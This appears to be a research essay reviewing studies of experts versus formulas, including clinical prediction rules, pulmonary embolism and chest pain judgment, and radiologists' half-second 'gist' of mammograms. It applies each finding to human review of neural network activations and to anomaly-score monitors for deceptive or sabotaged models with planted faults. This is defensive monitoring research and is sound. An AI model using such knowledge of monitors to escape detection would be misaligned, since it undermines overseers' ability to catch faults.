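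Trials with dermoscopy, in which the doctor views the skin through a lighted magnifier, have had more mixed results. In a 2003 study by Argenziano and colleagues, 40 experienced users assessed 108 lesions over the internet, using three checklists and *pattern analysis*, which considers the overall arrangement of colors and structures. They caught a similar share of the melanomas with all four methods but wrongly flagged fewer harmless lesions with pattern analysis. Changing a cut-off would have reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, so the experts were better at telling the lesions apart when they looked at the whole pattern.

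Non-experts, by contrast, caught the fewest melanomas with pattern analysis and the most with one of the checklists in a 2005 trial by Dolianitis and colleagues. Pattern analysis requires remembering many patterns, and a checklist can partly make up for not having that memory. Users of pattern analysis also learn names for the patterns and can say which one they saw, so the method isn't pure gestalt judgment.

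### The case for formulas

Psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of combining information about a person. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines the clinical method as informal thinking by a person, sometimes after discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Both methods can use the same data, including an interviewer's ratings, so the mechanical method may still depend on human observation.

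Meehl had about 20 comparisons to work with. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 from research on human health and behavior. On average, the mechanical method was about 10% more accurate. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinical method was substantially better in 6% to 16%. In about half, neither had much of an advantage. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl put the share of studies favoring the clinician at no more than 5%. That share depends on how large a difference must be to count, but clinicians do not come out ahead under any cutoff.

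Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives a typical example from the University of Oregon. Professors rated psychology students a few years after admission, and Dawes compared those ratings with predictions made at admission. The admissions committee's judgments correlated with the ratings at only 0.19. A regression on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college correlated at 0.38, and giving those three measures equal weight raised this to 0.48. The committee's figure came from only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year, so how far it fell short of the two formulas is uncertain.

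Equal weights can beat weights fitted to the data when samples are small, because fitted weights pick up chance patterns. Dawes writes that fitted weights need about 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they do better on new cases. Anyone building a monitor from a handful of confirmed faults has far fewer, so a plain sum of a few well-chosen features might be the better anomaly score.

A formula can be more accurate than the expert it imitates. In *bootstrapping*, a researcher fits a formula to an expert's judgments, not to the true outcomes, and uses it in the expert's place. Goldberg did this in 1970 for 29 clinical psychologists who had diagnosed neurosis or psychosis from personality-test profiles. For 26 of them, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist. The usual explanation is that the formula applies the expert's general policy without the day-to-day inconsistency.

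Dawes knew of one published exception. In 1976, Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They classified 74% correctly on average, and the formulas that imitated them got 72%. Libby concluded that highly skilled judges had beaten the formulas based on their judgments. But many of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them before fitting, 72% of the formulas beat the loan officers. As with the badly chosen anomaly scores in the previous section, the person's advantage depended on how the researcher had built the rule.

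### The broken leg

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to predicting an individual's behavior from group statistics. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because something about that person may matter more than the group. Meehl accepted that this can happen. In an example retold in the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, a formula predicts that someone will go to the movies, but a clinician who knows that the person has just broken a leg, a fact the formula doesn't include, can confidently predict the opposite.

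The broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because anyone can verify it and it almost always keeps people at home. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have information that clear, and so should rarely overrule a valid formula. Frequent overruling does harm because reversing a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the reversed cases. If the formula is right 90% of the time, the person must be very good at finding the other 10%.

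A researcher who reviews a monitor's alarms might know a fact that justifies overriding the rule (a "broken leg"), for instance that an engineer changed the prompt format last night and harmless inputs now produce unusual activations. A feeling that a plot "looks fine" does not justify an override. It may still carry information, but as one more predictor. Recording it and checking it against known outcomes would show how much weight it deserves.

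### People rate the parts, a formula combines them

People chose the variables for the formulas in these studies, deciding that grades matter and that higher grades are better. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing what to look at and coding it, but bad at combining the results. Chess masters, for example, consider no more moves than weaker experts, but they know which moves to look at.

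In Einhorn's 1972 study, which Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded various characteristics of each biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each patient survived. The correlations were close to zero, and some went in the wrong direction. Yet a regression on the characteristics that the same doctors had coded did predict survival. The doctors had noticed the relevant features but lost that information when they formed an overall impression.

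The comparison was not quite fair to the doctors. They rated severity instead of predicting survival time, and only the regression was fitted to the survival data. With the same feedback, the doctors might have learned to combine the characteristics better. Still, the study shows that an overall impression can have no predictive value even when the characteristics it is based on do.

For activations, reviewers could similarly answer several narrow questions about each display, such as whether a cluster has split in two, whether a feature is active on unrelated inputs, or whether a circuit contains an unexpected connection. A formula would then combine the answers. People would still make the judgments that a program may be unable to make, and their answers would leave a record that others can check. However, a weighted sum works best when each answer shifts suspicion in the same direction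 regardless of the others. If a split cluster is only worrying when the unexpected connection is also present, the formula needs a term for the combination, and someone has to think of including it.

### Why diagnostic rules rarely beat doctors

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found little sign that diagnostic rules easily outperform doctors, contrary to what one would expect from Meehl and Grove. It covered 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles, throat infections and malaria. Each study compared doctors' judgments with a rule's results for the same patients, then used a test or follow-up to establish who had the condition. The main measure was the share of patients cleared by the doctor or the rule who in fact had the condition.

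| Missed cases, rule compared with doctors | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 36 | 78% |
| More missed by the rule | 8 | 17% |
| Fewer missed by the rule | 2 | 4% |

The rule raised fewer false alarms in 9 of the 36 similar comparisons. In the two where it missed fewer cases, it raised more false alarms, so no rule did better on both measures.

"Similar" here means that a statistical test found no clear difference, and some of the studies were too small to find one. A study of ankle injuries by Singh-Ranger and Marathias had 18 patients, three of whom had fractures. Sanders and colleagues also judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Some of these biases favor the rules, since researchers often calculated the rule's result afterwards and may have known who was ill. Others favor the doctors, many of whom filled in a form listing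 the relevant symptoms, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences come from different cut-offs. The designers of a rule may set its cut-off very low so as to miss almost nobody, while each doctor has an unstated cut-off that varies from day to day. One can check this explanation against the review's own figures by converting sensitivity and specificity into d′, with the formula from the first section. Here are three of the larger differences, from studies by Kline and colleagues (pulmonary embolism), Leibovici and colleagues (bacteria in the blood) and Wang and colleagues (deep vein thrombosis):

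| Condition | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Doctors | 71% | 69% | 1.05 |
| | PERC rule | 96% | 25% | 1.08 |
| Bacteria in the blood | Doctors | 53% | 84% | 1.07 |
| | Leibovici rule | 97% | 60% | 2.13 |
| Deep vein thrombosis | Doctors | 76% | 89% | 1.93 |
| | Wells score | 62% | 72% | 0.89 |

A difference in cut-offs explains the pulmonary embolism result almost perfectly. In that study of over 8,000 patients, the rule was no better than the doctors at telling sick patients from healthy ones, but it caught far more cases because it flagged patients much more readily. A difference in cut-offs can't fully explain the results of the other two studies. The rule for blood infections seems to have separated the patients much better than the doctors did, though only 36 of the patients were infected and the estimate is rough. For deep vein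 thrombosis, the doctors did better on both measures. So when a person and a rule disagree, a difference in cut-offs should be the first explanation considered, but it has to be checked each time.

Five of the 46 comparisons tested a rule against doctors who knew its result and could overrule it. In Fenyo's study of 830 patients with suspected appendicitis, surgeons who had seen the score operated on every patient with the disease and on 9% of those without it. The score alone would have missed 10% of the cases, with about the same number of false alarms. Combining the surgeons' judgment with the score appears to have worked better than the score alone, but the study may overstate the surgeons' accuracy. Surgeons confirm appendicitis mainly by operating, so if they sent home someone whose appendicitis then cleared up by itself, the study would have counted that person as healthy.

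The contrast with Meehl's findings is probably due to the extra information that doctors in an emergency department have. They can see how a patient breathes or answers questions, and much else that isn't among the handful of items on a scoring sheet. Dawes found no study in which experts beat a formula when both used the same coded information. The doctors may combine information no better than psychologists do, and simply have more of it. If the same holds for activations, people will have the best chance of beating a threshold rule when their display shows information that the anomaly score doesn't include.

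### Clots in the lungs

Gestalt judgment has its best record in diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors estimate the likelihood of a clot before deciding whether to order a scan. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* (Thomas, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,038 patients in which doctors' unaided estimates had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the Wells score and 0.66 for the revised Geneva score. AUC doesn't depend on a single cut-off, so a more cautious choice of cut-off can't explain the gap.

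The doctors look less exceptional in a larger body of evidence, a meta-analysis of 52 studies with 55,268 patients that Thomas and colleagues also report. Gestalt judgment had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 51%. The Wells score had 84% and 58% at one cut-off, and 60% and 80% at a stricter one. Converting to d′ gives about 1.1 for gestalt judgment and between 1.0 and 1.2 for the various scores. These figures come from different sets of patients, so small differences between them mean little. Thomas and colleagues conclude that doctors may use either gestalt judgment or a score, but add that gestalt judgment is less certain when the doctor is inexperienced.

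Medson, Yu and colleagues (2022) favor the rules in *Comparing 'clinical hunch' against clinical decision support systems*. They reviewed the records of 1,566 emergency patients scanned for pulmonary embolism at one hospital. Of the scans that doctors seemed to have ordered on a hunch, 15% showed a clot. Among patients who met the criteria for a scan under each of four rules, 18% to 26% had a clot, depending on the rule.

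The hunches may still have been as accurate as the rules. The figure is the share of alarms that turned out to be real, and a stricter cut-off raises that share but misses more cases. Three of the four rules also used the result of a blood test, and the researchers classified a scan as a hunch only when the doctor had not ordered that test. The study also left out patients the doctors had decided not to scan. Some doctors may have had other motives for mentioning pulmonary embolism in a request, since doing so gets a patient scanned within an hour instead of three.

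The records do show how much a rule can depend on judgment. The Wells score gives three points if the doctor thinks pulmonary embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis, and a total of five or more counts as "likely". The researchers couldn't tell from the records whether each doctor had thought this, so they calculated the score in two ways. When they gave every patient the three points, 844 were in the high-risk group. When they gave the points only to patients whose records mentioned pulmonary embolism as a possibility or referred to a rule, the group shrank to 147. Comparing the Wells score with gestalt judgment therefore partly compares that judgment with itself.

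### Blocked arteries in the heart

Acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, gives a less favorable picture. Dezman, Mattu and Body (2017), in *Utility of the History and Physical Examination*, review three studies of doctors' impressions of patients with chest pain or similar complaints:

| Study | Patients | What the doctors judged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kline | 840 | Likely cause of the symptoms | 0.64 |
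| Body | 458 | Likelihood of the syndrome | 0.76 |
| Carlton | 912 | How typical the pain was | 0.54–0.55 |

Carlton's study included only patients whose electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) hadn't settled the diagnosis. A doctor's impression would be most useful for these patients, but it was barely better than guessing. Doctors with more than two years of practice did no better than those with less than one, and Kline found similar accuracy among senior doctors, trainees and physician assistants. However, Carlton's doctors rated how typical the pain was, which is narrower than an overall impression of the patient.

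Mokhtari, Dryver and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt*, found much better judgment. Their doctors had seen the ECG and usually the first result for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. They then put each of 1,151 patients into one of four groups:

| Doctor's impression | Patients | Had the syndrome |
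|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 21 | 81% |
| Strong suspicion | 250 | 41% |
| Low suspicion | 439 | 6% |
| No suspicion | 441 | 0% |

These counts correspond to an AUC of about 0.88. The impressions were most reliable at the extremes, and "strong suspicion" was wrong more often than right. Some of the accuracy comes from the tests, and troponin also helped to determine the final diagnosis, which makes any judgment that used it look more accurate. The form also suggested definitions for the four groups, so the doctors' method was between gestalt judgment and a rule.

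A simple score can do about as well with the same kinds of information. The HEART score adds up points for the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. In *Prehospital risk stratification in patients with chest pain* (2021), it had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for troponin, its best single component. History, which is scored by how suspicious the patient's account sounds to the person taking it, had an AUC of 0.69 on its own. The HEART score is therefore close to Einhorn's method with biopsies, because it relies on human judgment for a component and combines the components by addition.

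### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions seemed remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough that visible cues reliably go along with outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

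Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, though at first they had trouble saying what they had noticed. Babies with infections change in consistent ways, and the nurses soon found out whether they had been right. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts also get plenty of practice, but their environment is too irregular for practice to help much. Formulas can do better than people when cues are weak but informative, because they consistently apply a slight regularity that a person may never notice.

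Kahneman and Klein warn against using confidence as a guide, since people also feel sure of intuitions formed without either condition. Feedback can mislead as well. They retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so caused the infections that confirmed the hunches.

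The two conditions help explain the results from emergency medicine, though those studies weren't designed to test them. Doctors soon get test results for both clots and heart trouble, so feedback alone probably doesn't account for the difference, but regularity might. Dezman and colleagues conclude that "typical" symptoms cannot confirm acute coronary syndrome and "atypical" ones cannot exclude it. If symptoms hardly distinguish the sick from the healthy, ten years of looking at them won't produce good intuition, which would explain why experience brought no benefit.

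### Do people who inspect activations meet the conditions?

In one way, a neural network is far more regular than a patient. Its weights stay fixed after training, and researchers can run the same input again and record essentially the same activations, or change one word and see what else changes. Someone who studies a single model for months could learn a great deal about what its activations normally look like.

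That knowledge may not carry over to the next model. On the city-population task in the previous section, the average detector did well on Mistral but no better than guessing on Llama, although the researchers had tried to plant the same fault in both. This result comes from detector scores rather than human reviewers, but a person who had learned to spot the fault in Mistral's activations would have had little reason to expect the same signs in Llama's. New versions of a model may also rearrange its features and make a reviewer's remembered cases out of date, a problem doctors don't have because human lungs stay the same from year to year.

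Feedback is the harder condition to meet. If one case in 10,000 has a fault, a reviewer who looks at 200 randomly chosen plots a day will see about one fault every 50 working days, and a reviewer who misses it will probably never find out. Radiologists who read mammograms also see few cancers, but they eventually learn of many of their mistakes from biopsies and later scans. Reviewers of activations have no comparable test for most suspected faults, so planting faults may be the only practical way to give them enough cases with known answers.

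A researcher who suspects that a feature causes bad behavior can switch it off and see within minutes whether the behavior changes. This quick feedback teaches researchers which features affect an output, but not which strange-looking patterns are harmless, unless they also run the experiment on patterns they would otherwise have ignored. Retraining a model after seeing a suspicious plot is even less informative, because retraining changes the plot whether or not there was a fault.

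Kahneman and Klein note that professionals often have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others, and may not know which are which. Interpretability researchers are probably in this position. They can test their reading of a curve detector against thousands of images in an afternoon, so their intuitions about such units have had a chance to become good. They have had no comparable feedback on their sense of what a deceptive or sabotaged model looks like. For judging whether a model is deceptive or sabotaged, Einhorn's approach is safer than asking reviewers for an overall verdict. Reviewers rate specific parts of the display, and a formula combines the ratings, weighting them equally until there are enough confirmed faults to fit better weights.

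## What do radiologists pick up in half a second?

Doctors who spend several minutes with a patient can weigh the symptoms one by one, even if their final verdict is a gestalt judgment. Researchers can largely prevent this weighing by showing an image for only half a second, which leaves time for perhaps two eye movements. They call a radiologist's rating after such a glimpse the *gist signal*. The experiments used mammograms (breast X-rays), not displays of neural networks, but they directly test whether a first impression contains information.

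### The half-second experiment

*Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) tested 23 breast radiologists and breast physicians. A cross first drew the reader's eyes to the center of the screen, and then a mammogram of one breast appeared for 500 milliseconds. A white mask with the same outline followed, to cut off further visual processing. The reader rated the mammogram on a slider from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal), with no time limit and no feedback.

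Each reader rated 200 images, 40 of each of five kinds. The normal images came from women who were still free of cancer two years later. The "earlier" images came from women who developed cancer within two years, although radiologists had reported the images as normal at the time. Brennan and colleagues then calculated how well each reader separated the other four kinds from the normal images:

| Images compared with normal ones | Median AUC | Range across readers |
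|---|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 0.81 | 0.65–0.92 |
| Healthy breast opposite a cancer | about 0.65 | 0.48–0.73 |
| Earlier image, signs visible in hindsight | about 0.65 | 0.48–0.75 |
| Earlier image, no visible sign | 0.555 | 0.45–0.67 |

Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.81 means a reader with a balanced criterion would classify about 74% of the images correctly. An AUC of 0.555 corresponds to 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

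Twenty of the 23 readers scored an AUC above 0.5 on the earlier images with no visible sign, which would be very unlikely if each reader were guessing independently. But they all rated the same images. With 40 images in each group, chance typically moves an AUC by about 0.065. If the 40 women who later developed cancer happened to have breasts that looked slightly more unusual, most of the readers would have scored above 0.5. Brennan and colleagues showed that one or two striking images did not produce the result, but the set as a whole could still be unrepresentative.

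Other experiments make luck a less likely explanation. In *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, Evans, Kulpan and Wolfe (2019) ran four studies with 59 expert observers, using images of both breasts taken three years before any cancer became visible. They report that the signal was already detectable.

Brennan and colleagues also found that readers who did better on visible cancers tended to do better on the earlier images with no visible sign of cancer (correlation 0.59). They take this as evidence of a general ability to perceive the gist. However, they compared every kind of image with the same 40 normal ones, so a reader who happened to rate those accurately would have scored higher on every comparison.

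### A signal without a location

In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) asked radiologists to rate single-breast images and then click on a blank outline to show where the abnormality was. The radiologists separated abnormal from normal images with a d′ of 1.16, but their clicks landed on the abnormality no more often than random clicks would. A radiologist who had glimpsed a lesion should have had some idea where it was. Evans and colleagues concluded that the radiologists had responded to a *global signal*, some property spread across the breast tissue.

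Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, challenged this conclusion. They showed 12 experienced readers images for 250 or 1,000 milliseconds. Half of the images contained a single mass. In dense breasts, where masses are hard to see, readers who correctly reported a mass after 250 milliseconds clicked on it 11% of the time, compared with 4% for random clicks. Counting clicks within 27 millimeters of the mass raised the hit rate to 20%, compared with 9% by chance.

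Some of the remaining cases were probably lucky guesses. Suppose a reader sees and locates 8 of 20 masses, and answers "mass" on 30% of the images where they see nothing. They will guess "mass" on about 4 of the 12 images where they missed the mass, and usually click in the wrong place. These guesses look like detection without localization. In dense breasts, Carrigan and colleagues found no more such cases than guessing would produce.

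Chance-level clicking is therefore weak evidence for a global signal. Results from images without a lesion are much stronger evidence, and Carrigan and colleagues accept that their criticism does not explain them. In the same experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists who saw only the healthy breast opposite a cancer still reached a d′ of 0.59. In another experiment, radiologists saw square patches covering about an eighth of a breast, and patches without a lesion, from either the affected or the opposite breast, gave a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40.

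If eight patches carried independent information, combining them would multiply d′ by √8, or about 2.8, to between 0.9 and 1.1. The whole opposite breast gave a d′ of only 0.59, so the patches probably share much of their information, although different radiologists may have taken part in the two experiments.

Brennan and colleagues checked in another way whether readers were catching lucky glimpses of lesions. If so, they should have given higher ratings to images whose lesions were large or near the center of the screen. The average ratings of the two best readers showed no clear relationship with lesion size or position, though 40 images of each kind are too few to rule out a small one.

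The signal seems to lie in fine detail. When Evans and colleagues blurred images of both breasts to remove the fine detail, d′ fell from 1.06 to 0.26. When they removed only the coarse structure, d′ was still about 0.96. *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* (Evans and Raat, 2023) extended these tests to 34 radiologists and focused on images taken before any lesion was visible. If the same holds for plots of activations, shrinking or smoothing them to make them easier to read could remove the information a reviewer would respond to.

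### Are radiologists just noticing dense tissue?

Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, and women with dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer, so a reader could do better than chance by giving higher ratings to whiter images. Brennan and colleagues measured density by computer and found no significant difference between the normal images and any of the other four kinds. Evans and colleagues had other radiologists rate the density of the study's images, and these ratings barely correlated with the gist ratings (0.02 and 0.06 in two experiments).

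This evidence isn't conclusive. Ratings based only on density would have done about as well as the radiologists did on the opposite breast, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a larger experiment might find a link.

A later experiment accidentally provided a better test. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) discovered that their images taken before women developed cancer were less dense than their normal ones. Anyone who relied on density would have rated the pre-cancer images as more normal. Untrained viewers did, but radiologists rated them as more abnormal. Radiologists may still take density into account, but they cannot be relying on it alone.

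### Skill or pareidolia?

Pareidolia alone would give an AUC of 0.5, and all 23 of Brennan's readers scored higher than that on visible cancers. This doesn't show whether the ability comes from training or whether anyone would notice that these images look odd.

Raat and colleagues gave 23 psychology students a short slide presentation on how mammograms work and what abnormalities look like. The students then rated 80 images twice, once after half a second and once with as much time as they wanted. Their overall d′ was indistinguishable from zero both times, with moderate statistical evidence that they had no ability. They may still have had some success with visible lesions, since mistakenly relying on density would have lowered their scores on the earlier images, and so their overall d′.

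The students' ratings were not random, however. The students seem to have relied on the same misleading cue. People who agree that a plot of activations "looks wrong" may also be reacting to the same irrelevant feature, so their agreement does not rule out pareidolia.

Raat and colleagues found no consistent benefit from giving radiologists more time either. Sixteen radiologists saw the images for half a second. Another 11 could look for as long as they liked but were told to go by their first impression, and they took 5.5 seconds on average. The second group had a higher d′ but not a clearly higher AUC. The comparison is rough because the first group saw both breasts at once and the second saw only one. It also doesn't cover full readings, in which radiologists deliberately search for lesions and do much better.

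### Real on average, unreliable in one person

In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 readers rated the same 160 images twice, about seven weeks apart. Their average AUC was 0.73 the first time and 0.72 the second for visible cancers, and 0.54 and then 0.59 for earlier images with no visible sign of cancer. These results don't independently confirm Brennan's, because the images were almost certainly the same. The two sets match exactly in breast density, lesion type and lesion location for every kind of image they share.

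Overall performance was steady, but the ratings of individual images were inconsistent. Gandomkar and colleagues measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from stable differences between images, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. The ICC between readers was 0.31, which counts as poor. Between each reader's first and second ratings, the median ICC was 0.52, and only 13 of the 39 readers reached 0.6, a common minimum standard in research.

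Yet when Gandomkar and colleagues averaged all 39 readers' ratings of each image, the averages from the two rounds agreed almost perfectly, with an ICC of 0.96. To see how this can happen, divide the variation in a single reader's ratings into 100 parts:

- About 31 parts reflect differences between images that all readers pick up, since the ICC between readers is 0.31.
- About 21 parts reflect a reader's own stable tendencies, such as always finding a certain texture suspicious. These raise agreement with oneself from 0.31 to 0.52.
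- The other 48 parts change from one occasion to the next.

Averaging 39 readers leaves the 31 shared parts intact, but it divides the personal parts and the noise by 39, to about 0.5 and 1.2. The averages from the two rounds should then agree at

(31 + 0.5) / (31 + 0.5 + 1.2) ≈ 0.96

which is what the researchers found. The images therefore differ in a stable way that radiologists perceive, but any single rating contains more noise and personal habit than shared signal. By the same arithmetic, averaging just five readers would raise the shared part from 31% of the variation to about 69%.

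Averages can agree closely and still be wrong, because averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If a thousand students all mistook low density for health, their average rating would be stable but wrong. Among radiologists, averaging appears to improve accuracy, though by less than it improves reliability. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) collected gist ratings from 19 radiologists on 60 cases. Individual radiologists had an average AUC of 0.77, while their averaged ratings had an AUC of 0.85.

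A single reader's strong sense that something is wrong is still informative. In the 2023 study, the 20 images that a reader rated highest in a session included 11 cancers and 2 normal images on average, where random selection would give 5 of each. But the 20 lowest-rated images included 5 cancers and 4 normal images, so a low rating was no reason to stop looking. None of the normal images contained harmless abnormalities, which might also have triggered false alarms.

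Cancer is much rarer in screening than in these test sets. An AUC of 0.73 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 67% when the two are set equal. Among 1,000 women, 3 of them with cancer, a reader at that level would flag 2 of the 3 and about 330 healthy women. Gandomkar and colleagues concluded that the gist signal is not reliable enough for clinical use.

### Does a first impression add to a careful look?

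A noisy signal can still be useful if its errors differ from those of other methods. In the 2021 study, the 19 radiologists later read the same 60 cases in the usual way, without being told they had seen them before. Among the cancers, the gist ratings were almost uncorrelated with the full-reading ratings (0.01). Multiplying the two ratings raised a reader's AUC by about 3% on average.

Among the normal cases, images with higher gist ratings tended to get more suspicious ratings in the full reading, although the correlation was weak (0.24). An image rated 50 points higher at a glance tended to score 0.85 higher on the five-point scale used for the full reading. The first impression may have biased what the radiologists later saw, or some healthy breasts may look suspicious under both conditions. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If first impressions do bias later readings,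 a reviewer of activations should record a first impression before inspecting the activations in detail and keep the two ratings separate.

In a second experiment, the 2021 study combined gist ratings with a score from a deep-learning program for detecting breast cancer. The researchers averaged the ratings of 53 radiologists for 80 cases, of which 20 were cancers, 40 had harmless abnormalities and 20 were normal. They then trained a simple classifier on the two scores, testing it each time on a case left out of its training:

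| Score | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average gist rating | 0.76 | 0.62–0.86 |
| Deep-learning program | 0.79 | 0.63–0.89 |
| Both combined | 0.88 | 0.79–0.94 |

If the errors of the two scores were unrelated, signal detection theory would predict a combined AUC of about 0.86. The result is therefore consistent with the radiologists and the program using different information. But the intervals overlap and there were only 20 cancers, so the true improvement could be much smaller.

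The table also describes a panel of 53 radiologists, which no clinic would assemble for each mammogram. When the researchers combined the program with one radiologist at a time, AUC improved for 34 of the 53, with changes ranging from a 6% loss to a 14% gain. The radiologists who helped were mostly those with better gist ratings. To choose them, a clinic would first have to test its radiologists on cases with known answers, since none of the study's measures of experience predicted who would do well.

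The program mainly searches for local signs of cancer, which may be why adding a global impression helped. A newer program that also uses the texture of the whole breast might gain less from one.

### Turning the gist into a score

If radiologists respond to a texture spread across the image, a program should be able to measure some of it. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, with 13 readers whose gist ratings had been unusually accurate in earlier work. The readers rated 4,191 mammograms, and the researchers averaged their ratings for each image. A program then calculated 130 features of each image, some describing the overall distribution of brightness and others describing how the brightness of nearby pixels varies together.

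A machine-learning model used these features to predict whether an image was in the top or bottom quarter of gist ratings, with an AUC of 0.79. Cancers tend to get higher ratings, so the model might have succeeded just by recognizing cancer. To check, the researchers trained separate models for each kind of image. The AUC was 0.82 for normal images and 0.83 for earlier images with no visible sign of cancer, so the features predicted radiologists' impressions, not just the presence of cancer. The AUC was lowest for images with cancer, at 0.69, though few of those had low ratings for the model to learn from.

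The most useful features were simple, such as the difference in brightness between the light and dark parts of the image, or how lopsided the distribution of brightness was. Radiologists may not use these features themselves, because they could be responding to others that vary with them. The task was also easier than predicting the rating of any image, because the middle half of the images was left out. Still, part of what feels like a single impression evidently corresponds to quantities a program can compute. *A Machine Learning Model Based on Global Mammographic Radiomic Features* applies the same approach to human error, predicting which normal mammograms radiology trainees find hardest.

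This is a form of bootstrapping, like Goldberg's formulas for clinical psychologists. A researcher could try the same with activations by having several experienced reviewers rate thousands of displays at a glance, averaging their ratings, and training a program to predict the averages. The program would apply the reviewers' shared impression consistently to far more cases than they could look at. It would also reproduce any mistakes they shared, so its scores would need testing on planted faults before anyone used them to trigger alarms.

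## Which cancers do radiologists catch that a fixed cut-off misses, and the reverse?

In ordinary breast screening, radiologists study each mammogram, rather than relying on a first impression, and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some screening programs now also use neural networks to score the same images, and a fixed cut-off turns each score into a yes or a no. We can therefore compare radiologists with a threshold rule on hundreds of thousands of cases. The networks are trained on images of known cancers, so their closest counterpart among activation monitors is a probe, not a distance score.

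### Equal accuracy, different cancers

Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, ran a commercial program on 249,402 past screenings from southern Denmark. Two radiologists had read each mammogram independently, and a third had decided when they disagreed. The researchers set the program's cut-off so that its specificity matched the first radiologist's, 97.7%, and counted how many of 2,033 cancers the program and that radiologist had each flagged. Some of the 2,033 were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one.

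The first radiologists flagged 63.5% of the cancers and the program flagged 62.6%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet on 23% of the cancers, one of the two raised an alarm and the other did not. These figures imply roughly the following split:

| Who flagged the cancer | Cancers (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,050 | 52% |
| First radiologist only | 240 | 12% |
| Program only | 225 | 11% |
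| Neither | 520 | 25% |

Two radiologists disagree almost as often as a radiologist and a program do. The study's figures imply that about 400 of the cancers, or 20%, went to a third radiologist, nearly always because the first two had disagreed. Much of the 23% is therefore probably ordinary disagreement between any two imperfect readers, rather than evidence that people and programs see different things.

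The program and the radiologists also did not specialize in clearly different kinds of cancer. The first radiologists flagged more of the invasive cancers up to 10 millimeters across (394 of 568, against 347 for the program), and the program flagged more of those between 21 and 50 millimeters (211 of 377, against 174). But the program's lead on larger cancers came entirely from interval cancers, which may have grown for many months between the mammogram and diagnosis, when doctors measure their size. Among cancers found at screening, the radiologists were ahead. For invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, the two were almost level, with 118 and 119 of 228.

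### A yardstick that favors radiologists

The results look quite different depending on which cancers one counts:

| Cancers counted | First radiologist | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (1,475) | 84.9% | 78.4% |
| Interval cancers (558) | 7.0% | 21.0% |
| Both groups (2,033) | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Both groups plus cancers found later | 31.5% | 35.1% |

A cancer counted as "found at screening" only if radiologists recalled the woman and tests then confirmed the disease. If only the program would have flagged a woman, nobody tested her. Her cancer counted as an interval cancer that the program had caught if it was found before the next screening, but if it was found later, the main analysis treated the program's alarm as false. A radiologist's alarm was less likely to be counted as false in this way, because it could lead to a biopsy within weeks.

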